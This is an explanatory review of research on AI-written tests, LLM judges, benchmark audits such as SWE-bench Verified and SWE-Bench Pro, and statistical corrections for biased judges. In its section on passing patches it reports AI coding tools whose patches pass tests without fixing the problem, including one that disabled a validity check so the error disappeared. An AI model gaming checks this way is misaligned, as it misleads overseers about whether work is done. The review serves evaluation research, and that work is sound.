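Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, counted the tests that enforce a bug. They took 318 faulty methods (small units of a program) from open-source Java projects, along with the corrected versions, and had 11 models write tests for them. They call a test *misguided* if the faulty method passes it and the corrected one fails, and *effective* if the reverse happens.

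One of the methods, "equals", should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents. The faulty version reports that they differ if Java stores them as different types of object. A model that saw this version wrote a test requiring the wrong answer.

Zhao and colleagues also had each model describe what the faulty method was meant to do, then write tests from that description. The table gives the average number of tests of each kind, out of roughly 3,500 to 4,600 per model.

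| What the model saw when writing tests | Misguided | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected method | 16 | 304 |
| Faulty method | 138 | 104 |
| Faulty method and its own description | 146 | 122 |
| Faulty method, with instructions to look for bugs first | 174 | 138 |
| Its own description only | 113 | 187 |
| Its own description only, written after looking for bugs | 87 | 230 |
| Neither the method nor a description | 64 | 95 |

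When models wrote tests for faulty code, replacing the code with a description raised the number of effective tests by almost 80%. The model that wrote the tests had also written the description from the faulty code, so the description contained no outside information. Adding the description while leaving the faulty code in view barely helped. The models could often infer the intended behaviour from the method's name and the surrounding code, but they relied on the faulty code when they could see it.

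Of the 318 descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote after looking for bugs, 48 preserved the original bug and 198 described the correct behaviour. Half of the 48 led to at least one misguided test, compared with 7% of the others.

A more capable model may not solve the problem. Models that wrote a larger share of effective tests from correct code also tended to write a larger share of misguided tests from faulty code, with a correlation of 0.72. A model that is good at working out what code does will do the same with faulty code.

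Researchers have often overlooked this problem because they gave the models correct code. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) reviewed earlier evaluations of test-writing models. All of these evaluations showed the models the code under test, and only one considered that this code might be faulty.

### Supplying the missing rules

A checker that can't see the code still won't know about a requirement that nobody gave it. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) tested what happens when the checker has the requirements and the producer doesn't. Models wrote small programs from short requests that left out some edge cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote the tests in every condition, without seeing the programs. Separate hand-written tests, which no model saw, determined whether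 each program was correct.

On the eight main tasks, 30 of the 48 programs were faulty. The number that the tests caught depended on what the test-writer had:

| Information or instruction | Faulty programs caught |
|---|---|
| Request only | 0 of 30 |
| Request only, twice as many tests | 3 of 30 |
| Request, with instructions to plan the tests first | 2 of 30 |
| Request, with instructions to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 of 30 |
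| Request and the full rules, as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| Request and the full rules, as a list with one test per rule | 30 of 30 |

The content of the rules mattered much more than their format. In one task, a program had to write a length of time as text, leaving out any unit that was zero. The request didn't mention that requirement. When the test-writer didn't have the rules, its tests required "1h 0m 0s" instead of "1h", and the repair step changed programs to match. None of the final programs were correct in that case, but all of them were when the test-writer had the rules.

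Haeri and Ghelichi wrote these tasks and rules themselves and chose requests with gaps, so the results were bound to favor a checker that knew the missing rules. But they also ran six tasks based on published standards. On those, tests written with the rules caught every faulty program, while tests written with the edge-case reminder caught 32%. On eight tasks where the difficulty lay in the algorithm, they found no faults among 45 valid programs, so neither checker had anything to catch.

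The benefit also depends on the rules being complete and correct. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught only 6 of the 30 faulty programs. They describe this as a graceful decline because the remaining tests were accurate, but 24 faulty programs still passed. When they added a wrong rule, the tests caught all 30 because the correct rule was still on the list. If the wrong rule had replaced the correct one, as when the parking clerk types "working days", a faulty program could have passed.

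### The right input with the wrong expected output

Written requirements don't always produce such good results. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected 6,066 hard-to-find faults in programs written by the same five models that Konstantinou and colleagues used. On average, the models' tests made about a third of these faults affect the output, but caught only 1% to 2% of them. The tests often used the right input but expected the wrong output.

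Hamidi and colleagues then kept the inputs that had exposed a fault, hid the program, and asked the model to work out the expected output from the task description. The catch rate rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average for one group of test suites, selected by how well they detected small artificial changes to the code. In the best case, it rose from 1% to 28.6%. The tests in that case had made 77% of the faults affect the output, so the model still missed more than half of those faults.

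The average gain is uncertain. Hamidi and colleagues report no change in catch rates for the test suites they selected by code coverage. They explain that only the expected outputs had changed, but better expected outputs should have raised the catch rate.

The ceiling of roughly 30% doesn't contradict the perfect score in Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment. Hamidi and colleagues gave the checker a benchmark's task description, which usually contained little or nothing that the producer hadn't seen, while Haeri and Ghelichi's checker had a list of the rules that the producer was missing. Hamidi and colleagues also deliberately kept the hardest fault for each task.

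*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) also reports mixed results. Models that wrote expected outputs from business requirements followed the requirements more closely than the existing code, but were much less reliable for some bugs than others. The information can also be so specific that it nearly gives away the bug. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a model that saw the bug report and the fix wrote tests that caught 20 of 29 bugs, while general tests that people had already written caught 5. This approach is useful for preventing a known bug from returning, but not for finding new bugs, because it needs the fix first.

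### Reference answers for judges

A reference answer is the most direct extra information to give an LLM judge. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had judges grade 1,200 answers to questions about mathematics, reasoning and finance. The judges worked without a reference, with one they had written themselves, or with one a person had written or corrected. The table shows how well two of the judges agreed with human graders (higher is better), depending on whether the judge could answer the question itself.

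| Judge | Its own answer | No reference | Its own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

GPT-4o was poor at judging answers to questions it couldn't answer itself. Having it write a reference answer first hardly helped, as this was another attempt by the same model with the same knowledge. Giving it a human-written reference removed the weakness.

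The experiment probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because the human graders saw the same human references as the judge. If a reference was wrong, the graders and the judge could agree because both followed it.

Some benchmarks give judges model-written references without checking them properly. Krumdick and colleagues examined 40 references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error, so a judge that follows it will reject the right answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation in its own benchmark, where a model calibrated on human scores supplied the labels for 39 of 54 groups of tasks.

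A reference can also be a list of criteria. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, giving the judge a detailed marking guide raised the correlation between its scores and an expert's from 0.204 to 0.627. This may overstate the guide's benefit, because someone without financial expertise wrote the instructions the judge used when it had no guide. Human graders who used the guide reached 0.965.

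Judges don't always follow the reference they receive. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to grade strictly by the reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy at this task fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Most of its errors were rejections of answers that matched the new reference. Accuracy hardly fell when the replacement matched the judge's own answer.

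Some of these replacements were absurd, such as naming someone who had never played football as the best goalkeeper, and a person might also hesitate to follow them. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell to 77.1%. Firmer instructions reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

The judges differed widely, although Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of LLM judges. GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 percentage points on any dataset, while Qwen-3-30B lost up to 49.3 and a version of it that reasons before answering lost up to 13.8. In judges that have this weakness, it matters most when an organisation's rules differ from general knowledge, because that is when the reference is most necessary. A judge that has learned that appeal periods normally count working days might reject a correct program even when given the council's definition.

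### Running the program and looking things up

A checker that only reads a program's code may be wrong about what the program does. Running the program shows what it does, but the checker still needs to know what it should have done.

Feedback from running tests can reinforce a mistake. Zhao and colleagues let models revise their tests over three rounds, using error messages from tests that had failed to run. Models that saw the faulty code gained 18 effective tests on average and 32 misguided ones. Models that worked from a description gained 36 effective tests and 18 misguided ones. The error messages helped both groups write tests that ran, but whether those tests were effective or misguided depended largely on whether the models had worked from the code or the description.

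Looking things up can give the checker a reference to compare against. For example, searching a publication database should reveal the slightly altered titles that models working from memory often missed in *HALLMARK*. But if the producer took a wrong figure from a web page and the checker finds the same page, the search will appear to confirm the error. A lookup helps most when the checker uses a more authoritative source than the producer did, such as the original accounts instead of an article about them.

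### False alarms from a checker that knows too little

The drawback of hiding information is that a checker that doesn't know the right answer has to guess. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, models that saw neither the code nor a description wrote fewer misguided tests on average than models that saw the faulty code or a description of it. But only 57% of their tests passed on either version of the method, compared with 81% of tests written from a description. Many of the rest required behaviour nobody intended.

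Haeri and Ghelichi measured false alarms on correct programs for three tasks with less obvious rules. Tests written with the full rules rejected no correct programs, while tests written with only the request and a reminder to test edge cases raised false alarms in 33% of checks. One program converted positive whole numbers into spreadsheet column names. All three sets of tests written without the rules required an error message for 0, which the specification didn't cover, but the correct program returned an empty name.

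Suppose this checker rejects 33% of correct programs and catches 60% of faulty ones, as it did on the main tasks. If 20 of 100 programs are faulty, it will reject 12 faulty programs and about 26 correct ones, so more than two-thirds of the programs it rejects will be correct. A coding agent that tries to repair every rejected program could then introduce more faults than it removes.

Replacing the code with a good description adds far fewer false alarms. When Zhao and colleagues did this for correct methods, the share of tests that gave false alarms rose only from 37.5% to 39.0%. Both figures are high enough that someone would have to examine failures before changing the code.

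### An ambiguous rule and a council record

The parking example shows when different information helps. Suppose the model interprets "within five days" as working days in 60% of conversations and as calendar days in the other 40%. It writes 100 programs in separate conversations, so 60 are wrong. The same model then checks each program in one of three ways:

| What the checker sees | Wrong programs passed | Right programs passed | Share of passed programs that are wrong |
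|---|---|---|---|
| The rule and the program, which it copies | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| The rule only, in a new conversation | 36 | 16 | 69% |
| The rule and a past decision by the council | 0 | 40 | 0% |

If the checker sees the program and takes its expected dates from it, every program passes. If the checker instead gets only the rule, in a new conversation, it chooses its own interpretation and passes the programs that match. It catches 24 of the 60 wrong programs, but also rejects 24 of the 40 right ones. A program that passes is then more likely to be wrong than an unchecked one, because the producer and checker agree most often on the more common interpretation, which here is the wrong one. The 48 disagreements are still useful if somebody takes them to the council, but not if an agent retries until a program passes.

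In the last row, the checker also sees that the council once rejected a Tuesday appeal against a notice that arrived the previous Wednesday. If the council counted working days, that appeal would have been on time. The checker can therefore rule out the working-days interpretation, even though it is the same model that made the mistake. A stronger model that saw only the three words would not have this evidence.

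### Separating new information from a new model

Developers who add a second checker often change the model and its information together. If the new checker catches more errors, they can't tell which change helped. An experiment could separate the two with four checkers:

| | Same information as the producer | Additional information |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as the producer | A | B |
| Different model | C | D |

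An experiment could compare four checkers. Checker A would be the same model as the producer and have the same information. B would be the same model with different information, C would be a different model with the same information, and D would differ in both. All four would judge the same outputs, some right and some wrong, in new conversations. Comparing A with B would show the effect of the information, and comparing A with C would show the effect of the model. Comparing B with D would show whether a different model still helps once the checker has different information.

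The two models would need to be about equally capable, or C might do better than A only because its model is stronger. The experimenters would also have to compare catch rates at the same false-rejection rate. They could add text to the prompts in A and C that matches the extra information in length but contains no new facts, in case a longer prompt changes how carefully a model works.

Existing studies have tested parts of this design. Haeri and Ghelichi repeated their comparison with six test-writing models from two companies. For every model, the tests written with the rules caught at least as many faults as those written without them, and raised no more false alarms. Krumdick and colleagues found that a small judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, with human-written references agreed with people more closely than the much stronger GPT-4o did with its own references. Better information helped more than a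 better model in that case, but a reference answer is about the most helpful information a judge can get.

A fifth condition would give the additional information to the producer as well. This might prevent more errors than a better-informed checker could catch, but any mistake in the information could then affect both the work and the check.

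## How often do benchmark tests depart from what the task asked?

Most of the experiments described so far use a benchmark's own tests or answer key to decide which outputs are wrong. If the tests or answer key contain errors, the catch rates calculated from them will be wrong too. Researchers have audited one family of coding benchmarks several times, and the audits disagree.

### How a code change becomes a test

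Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) took the tasks in *SWE-bench* from the history of open-source software. Developers call a report of a fault in a project an *issue*. A developer who fixes the fault submits the new code as a *pull request*, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's tests. They ran these tests on the code before and after the fix and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

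An AI model gets the issue's text and the old code, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests. The patch counts as right if it passes the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, along with others that check existing features.

The original developer wrote the new tests to check one particular fix, knowing how it worked. The tests didn't have to accept every other valid fix or reject every invalid one. In 60% of the tasks, only one test separates the fixed code from the unfixed code. The tests can also depend on details that the developer and the maintainers agreed on between themselves. In one task, the issue describes a program that ignores a setting called "copy". To pass, a patch must produce a warning with the exact wording of the original fix, which isn't in the issue.

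### Three reviewers per task

That example comes from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which describes an attempt to remove such tasks. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewers for each. It discarded a task if any reviewer found a serious problem. At least one reviewer objected to the description in 38.3% of the tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks for the new benchmark.

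The reviewers had to say whether the description was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. Nobody asked them to rate whether the tests would accept invalid ones, although they could mention this problem in a comment box. The review was therefore designed mainly to remove false rejections.

Some tests in SWE-bench Verified depart from what the task asked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports on a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description didn't mention, so any solution that used another name failed. In another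 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. For example, one task described only one of the three issues that the original pull request had fixed, but its tests covered all three.

OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It represents 82 of the 138 problems audited. If the engineers were right about those 82, the rate for the full benchmark of 500 problems is at least 16.4%. The audit did not cover the other 362 problems.

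Examining only the tasks a model failed turns up a high share of flawed tasks, and that share rises as models improve. Suppose 10 tasks in 100 have tests that reject every valid fix. A model that solves half of the other 90 fails 55 tasks, and flawed tests cause 10 of those failures, or 18%. A model that solves 85 of the 90 fails only 15, and flawed tests cause two-thirds of those. A similar effect may explain an extreme result in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), where experts re-examined 152 cases from three physics benchmarks and blamed the benchmark or its grading program in 148 and the model in four.

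A sample of failures also cannot reveal a single false acceptance, since a wrong patch that passes the tests counts as a success.

### Patches that pass without fixing the problem

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined successes on SWE-bench Verified. In one task, a geometry program wrongly reported imaginary coordinates. An AI tool's patch turned off the check in the situation where the error occurred. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but the program now accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

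SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang and colleagues took 877 patches from three AI tools that had passed SWE-bench and ran all of each project's tests on them, and 68 failed. They then had a model write tests to find inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the original fix, and found a difference in 260 patches. A difference may be harmless, so they inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, and could not decide on the other 51.

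From this they estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong, which would inflate the tools' scores by about six percentage points. The estimate counts only patches that were certainly wrong. If all 51 undecided patches were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. The range is wide mostly because vague issues often don't specify what the program should do.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the benchmark's tests and ran them on patches from the top 30 agents. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Yu and colleagues call all the rejected patches incorrect, but stronger tests can be too strict. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that the *SWE-ABS* team had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because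 those tests were tied to the original fix.

The research organisation METR used a different standard, the judgement of the maintainers who run the projects. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 of the original human fixes, much as they would in ordinary work, without being told which patches came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though maintainers had already merged all of them. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark.

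Maintainers rejected some patches over style, which no issue had asked about. But METR found a similar gap when it also accepted patches that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable, so small remaining objections are unlikely to explain it. The models also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better.

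The estimates of 11%, 20% and one-half measure different things. The first two are more relevant to a company that only needs the reported fault to go away, while METR's estimate of one-half is more relevant to a project that will have to maintain the code for years.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one of those issues, which seems hard to reconcile with the flaws that OpenAI found in most of its 138 problems. However, the 27 issues were a small, non-random sample. The reviewers also used different criteria. OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests were fair to someone who had read only the description, while METR's maintainers judged whether they would accept the patch. A maintainer may want exactly what the hidden tests require, even if the description doesn't mention it.

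### The replacement

In its February audit, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had tried to prevent unfair rejections in *SWE-Bench Pro* by adding written requirements to each task and, where needed, the names that the tests expected. Human reviewers also removed tests that were irrelevant to the task or too broad. As with SWE-bench Verified, the review had no step for finding tests that checked too little.

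OpenAI later audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The audit appeared after mid-June 2026, by which time the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. An automatic filter examined the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task.

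The agent pipeline found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. Both counts leave out any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter didn't flag. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds. Overly strict tests reject valid solutions because they demand details that the task didn't specify. Underspecified prompts have the same effect because they omit requirements that the tests enforce and a model could not reasonably infer.

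Misleading prompts describe the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. The Decoder gives an example in which the description called for one space and the hidden test required two. If the description is the authoritative standard, failing a solution with one space is a false rejection. If two spaces were intended, the test was right, but the model had no way to know.

Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions pass. This is the only one of the four types that mainly causes false acceptances.

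### Did the agents overlook weak tests?

The engineers chose low coverage as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), while the agent pipeline did so in 4.1% (about 30). This was the largest difference between the two groups. Low coverage is the flaw that lets wrong work pass, so if AI agents tend to miss it, a benchmark they have audited could still reward incomplete work.

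The engineers were stricter about everything, which explains part of the difference. If the agent pipeline had divided its 200 broken tasks among the four kinds in the same proportions as the engineers, it would have put about 55 under low coverage. General strictness therefore accounts for about 14 of the 39 missing tasks and leaves 25 unexplained.

Labelling differences could still explain those 25 tasks. The engineers often gave a task more than one label, and the two groups' categories overlapped in only 74% of cases. The agents may have noticed the weak tests in some of these tasks but labelled the tasks with a different flaw. OpenAI favours this explanation and describes the pipeline as conservative and prone to undercounting overlapping problems.

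A blind spot is also plausible. The agents studied how models had commonly failed each task, and a wrong patch that passes leaves no failure to study. But models can find weak tests when asked to. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, reports that a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks found lenient tests to be very common. In one task, users should have been able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supplied one. In another, the test for an "is not one of" operator expected the opposite of the right answer.

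The published totals don't show why the two counts differ, but OpenAI's records probably could. If the agents judged most of the engineers' 69 tasks to be sound, they missed the flaw. If they judged them broken for other reasons, the difference is mainly in the labels. A researcher also made the final decisions on the agents' side, and the engineers could read the pipeline's analysis after forming their own first opinion, so the unaided judgements of models and people may differ more than these figures do.

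Even if the agents missed weak tests, this would be a *shared* blind spot only if they overlooked the same requirements that coding models leave out. An experiment could start with tasks that have thorough tests and delete the tests for one requirement in each task. Half of the tasks would lose tests for a requirement that coding models often neglect, and the other half would lose tests for one they usually meet. Agents and engineers would then look for the untested requirement. If the agents did worse on the neglected requirements and the engineers did not, the agents would share the coding models' blind spot.

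How often tests depart from their tasks matters for newer benchmarks built with the help of models. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) starts from 1,144 tasks, including all 731 public ones from SWE-Bench Pro, and uses a language model to exclude those whose reference tests are weak or tied to one implementation. Any weak tests the model misses stay in the benchmark.

### Datacurve's audit

In May 2026, the company Datacurve published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro that reports 8% false acceptances and 25% false rejections. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes the method and gives slightly different figures, 8.5% and 24%. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, had ten model configurations attempt each three times, and used an LLM judge to decide whether each patch solved the problem.

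This design measures how often the tests wrongly passed or failed real patches, rather than how many tasks have flawed tests. A weak test causes an error only when a model submits a wrong patch that passes it, so low coverage could be common among the tasks and still cause fewer errors than strict tests do.

Datacurve doesn't say in its short summary what its percentages are percentages of. VentureBeat reads them as the share of wrong patches that passed and the share of right patches that failed, but they could also be shares of all patches. If half of the patches were right, Datacurve's figures would mean that 9.6% of passing patches were wrong on VentureBeat's reading, and 24% on the other.

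Another reason for caution is that Datacurve was promoting its own benchmark, DeepSWE, for which the same audit found error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve's LLM judge may also have accepted some of the coding models' mistakes, in which case the tests let through more wrong patches than the audit shows.

### Errors that people missed

Engineers and mathematicians wrote or reviewed most of these references and missed many errors. Supporters of AI auditing can reply that models now find many such errors.

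Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is a good example. According to systems-analysis.ru, a second mathematician had reviewed each problem without knowing who wrote it, and a later check of 35 problems found two wrong answers. Value the Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* puts the original estimate of the error rate at 7% to 10%. A later AI-assisted review found serious errors in about 42% of the problems, according to Tech Jack Solutions. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) shows that the new version, released on 12 June 2026, corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

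This is strong evidence that models can catch errors that experts miss. It doesn't show how many errors the models missed, and studies of AI auditors often can't show that either. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested an auditing system on 12 serious defects in a benchmark of scientific programming. The benchmark's creators confirmed all 12, and some made a task impossible. But the list contained only defects that auditing had found, so a defect that every auditor overlooked could not lower any auditor's score.

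### Sampling passes as well as failures

In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys of 612 medical questions. These included a random sample of 60 questions that all twelve models in the study had answered correctly, along with 107 that all twelve had missed and 445 on which four leading models had disagreed. Claude saw only the question, the options and the key. It objected to 136 keys, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, upheld 125 of the objections.

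Claude, the auditor, objected to none of the 60 questions that all twelve models got right, but a sample of 60 with no errors is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%. Claude is also a language model, so if an answer key repeated a common misconception that all twelve models had learned, Claude might well have learned it too.

In the same audit, at least eight of the twelve models chose the same "wrong" answer on 94 of the questions that all twelve missed. The objection to the answer key stood in 59 of those cases, and in 45 the second reviewer's own answer matched the models'. Some of the agreement in studies where models shared wrong answers is therefore likely to be agreement on the right answer, or on an equally defensible one.

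For a coding benchmark, an adequate audit would take random samples of passing and failing patches and judge both against what the task asked. Suppose a benchmark has graded 1,000 patches, of which 700 passed and 300 failed. Auditors examine 100 of each and find that 20 of the passes are wrong and 40 of the failures are right. Scaled up, the results are:

| | Really right | Really wrong | Total |
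|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Failed the tests | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 680 | 320 | 1,000 |

The tests caught only 180 of the 320 wrong patches (56%) and rejected 120 of the 680 right ones (18%). The benchmark's score of 70% is still close to the true figure of 68%, because the 140 wrong patches that passed nearly offset the 120 right ones that were rejected. Auditors who looked only at failures would find the 120 unfair rejections and raise the score to 82%, which is 14 points too high.

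The auditors shouldn't know which patches passed, or they may examine those less carefully. They also need to test each patch with new inputs meant to break it, since a wrong patch that has already passed one set of tests is likely to look convincing. They need a third verdict, "uncertain", for tasks that don't say what the right behaviour is. Wang and colleagues used it for 51 of the 77 patches they inspected, and they could not have learned what the people who reported the issues wanted by reading the code more carefully.

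## Can a small set of trusted labels correct a biased checker?

A developer who knows how often a checker passes wrong answers and fails right ones can calculate a producer's true accuracy from the checker's verdicts. The developer can therefore keep a flawed LLM judge and measure its errors instead of replacing it. Measuring them requires *trusted labels*, which are reliable grades, usually from people, for a sample of the outputs the judge has also graded. If the labels are wrong, as benchmark answer keys often are, the corrected score will be wrong too.

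### Working back from the judge's score

Let θ be the producer's true accuracy, *s* the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and *c* its catch rate. The judge passes a share *s* of the right answers and 1 − *c* of the wrong ones, so

judged accuracy = θ*s* + (1 − θ)(1 − *c*) = θ(*c* + *s* − 1) + (1 − *c*)

Solving for θ gives

true accuracy = (judged accuracy + *c* − 1) / (*c* + *s* − 1)

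Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose a judge accepts 96% of right answers and catches 25% of wrong ones. For every 100 answers, it passes the following:

| True accuracy | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.6 | 30.0 | 87.6% |
| 70% | 67.2 | 22.5 | 89.7% |

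The biased checker makes a ten-point gap between the models look like two points. The correction recovers both true figures. For the first model, it gives (0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21 = 0.60.

The denominator, *c* + *s* − 1, is called Youden's *J*. Here it is 0.21, so the judge shrinks every gap to about a fifth of its true size. The correction reverses this by dividing by *J*, which also magnifies any error in the measured rates. If *J* is zero, the judge passes right and wrong answers equally often, and no correction is possible.

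The correction fixes the overall score but doesn't change the checker's verdicts on individual answers. Of the first model's 87.6 passed answers, 30 are wrong, and the formula doesn't identify which ones.

### Fourteen judges in Singapore

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports similar rates from a study at the National University of Singapore. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People graded all the feedback from six of the models, and five of those took about 200 hours to grade.

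Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest catch rate, 53.5%, but also the lowest acceptance rate for valid feedback, 83.8%. About 26% of the invalid items got past all 14 judges.

Voting among the 14 judges helped only a little. A majority vote caught 19.2% of invalid items. Rejecting any item that at least four judges objected to raised this to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of valid items.

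Jain and colleagues then estimated every producer's accuracy and every judge's two rates together by finding the values that best fit all 196 combinations of producer and judge. Without human grades, the largest error was 15.8 percentage points. More judges would not have solved this problem, because different accuracies and judge rates can produce the same scores. For example, scores of 87.6% and 89.7% could come from the weak judge described above, or from a perfect judge grading two models that really are that accurate.

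With human grades for five producers, the average error on the sixth fell to 1.2 points. Five of the six producers had accuracies between 92.8% and 95.4%, so even ignoring the judges and averaging the other five producers' accuracies would have given an average error of about 2.3 points. The labels also covered roughly 5,000 pieces of feedback, which is not a very small set, although each producer had only 40 to 123 invalid pieces from which to measure a catch rate.

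### One catch rate for every producer

The Singapore method assumes that a judge's rates are the same for every producer, though Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may vary. A shared blind spot violates this assumption, because judges often accept more errors from models similar to themselves.

Suppose the judge still catches 25% of errors by the 60% model, which is related to it, but 50% of errors by the unrelated 70% model. It accepts 96% of right answers from both.

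| | True accuracy | Judged accuracy | Corrected with *c* = 25% for both | Corrected with each model's own *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model | 70% | 82.2% | 34.3% | 70% |
| Judge's relative | 60% | 87.6% | 60.0% | 60% |

The judge now ranks the worse model first, by 5.4 points. Correcting both models' scores with the catch rate measured on the relative's errors widens this false lead to 25.7 points. Only correcting each model's score with a catch rate measured on its own errors restores the right order.

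In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026), Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the correction still works when the labelled outputs and the outputs under evaluation contain different shares of right answers, as long as the judge's two rates are the same in both. If the rates depend on answer length, for example, they suggest correcting short and long answers separately. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also proposes a version that handles groups of outputs separately. But if the rates depend on who produced the answer, each producer needs its own group and its own labels.

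### A correction that made the result worse

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when one set of measured judge rates is used for two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions. Two judges read their reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer. The benchmark's answer key supplied the labels. Fiedler measured the judges' rates on Qwen's answers to a third of the questions and applied them to both models.

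On the 717 biology questions, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The estimates of its lead were:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with Qwen's rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction nearly doubled or tripled the false deficit, and its 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. With Mistral Large as the judge, it estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24%, but the true figure was 77%. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the intervals were too wide to be useful, with one running from −64 to +53 points.

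*Prediction-powered inference* adjusts the judge's score on unlabelled outputs by the average difference between the trusted labels and the judge's verdicts on labelled outputs from the same model. If the judge passes 88% of the unlabelled outputs, and passes 90% of a labelled sample in which only 62% are right, the estimate is 88 + (62 − 90) = 60%. The version that Fiedler used gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. It got the direction of the lead right but overstated its size, perhaps partly by chance, since the questions were divided only once.

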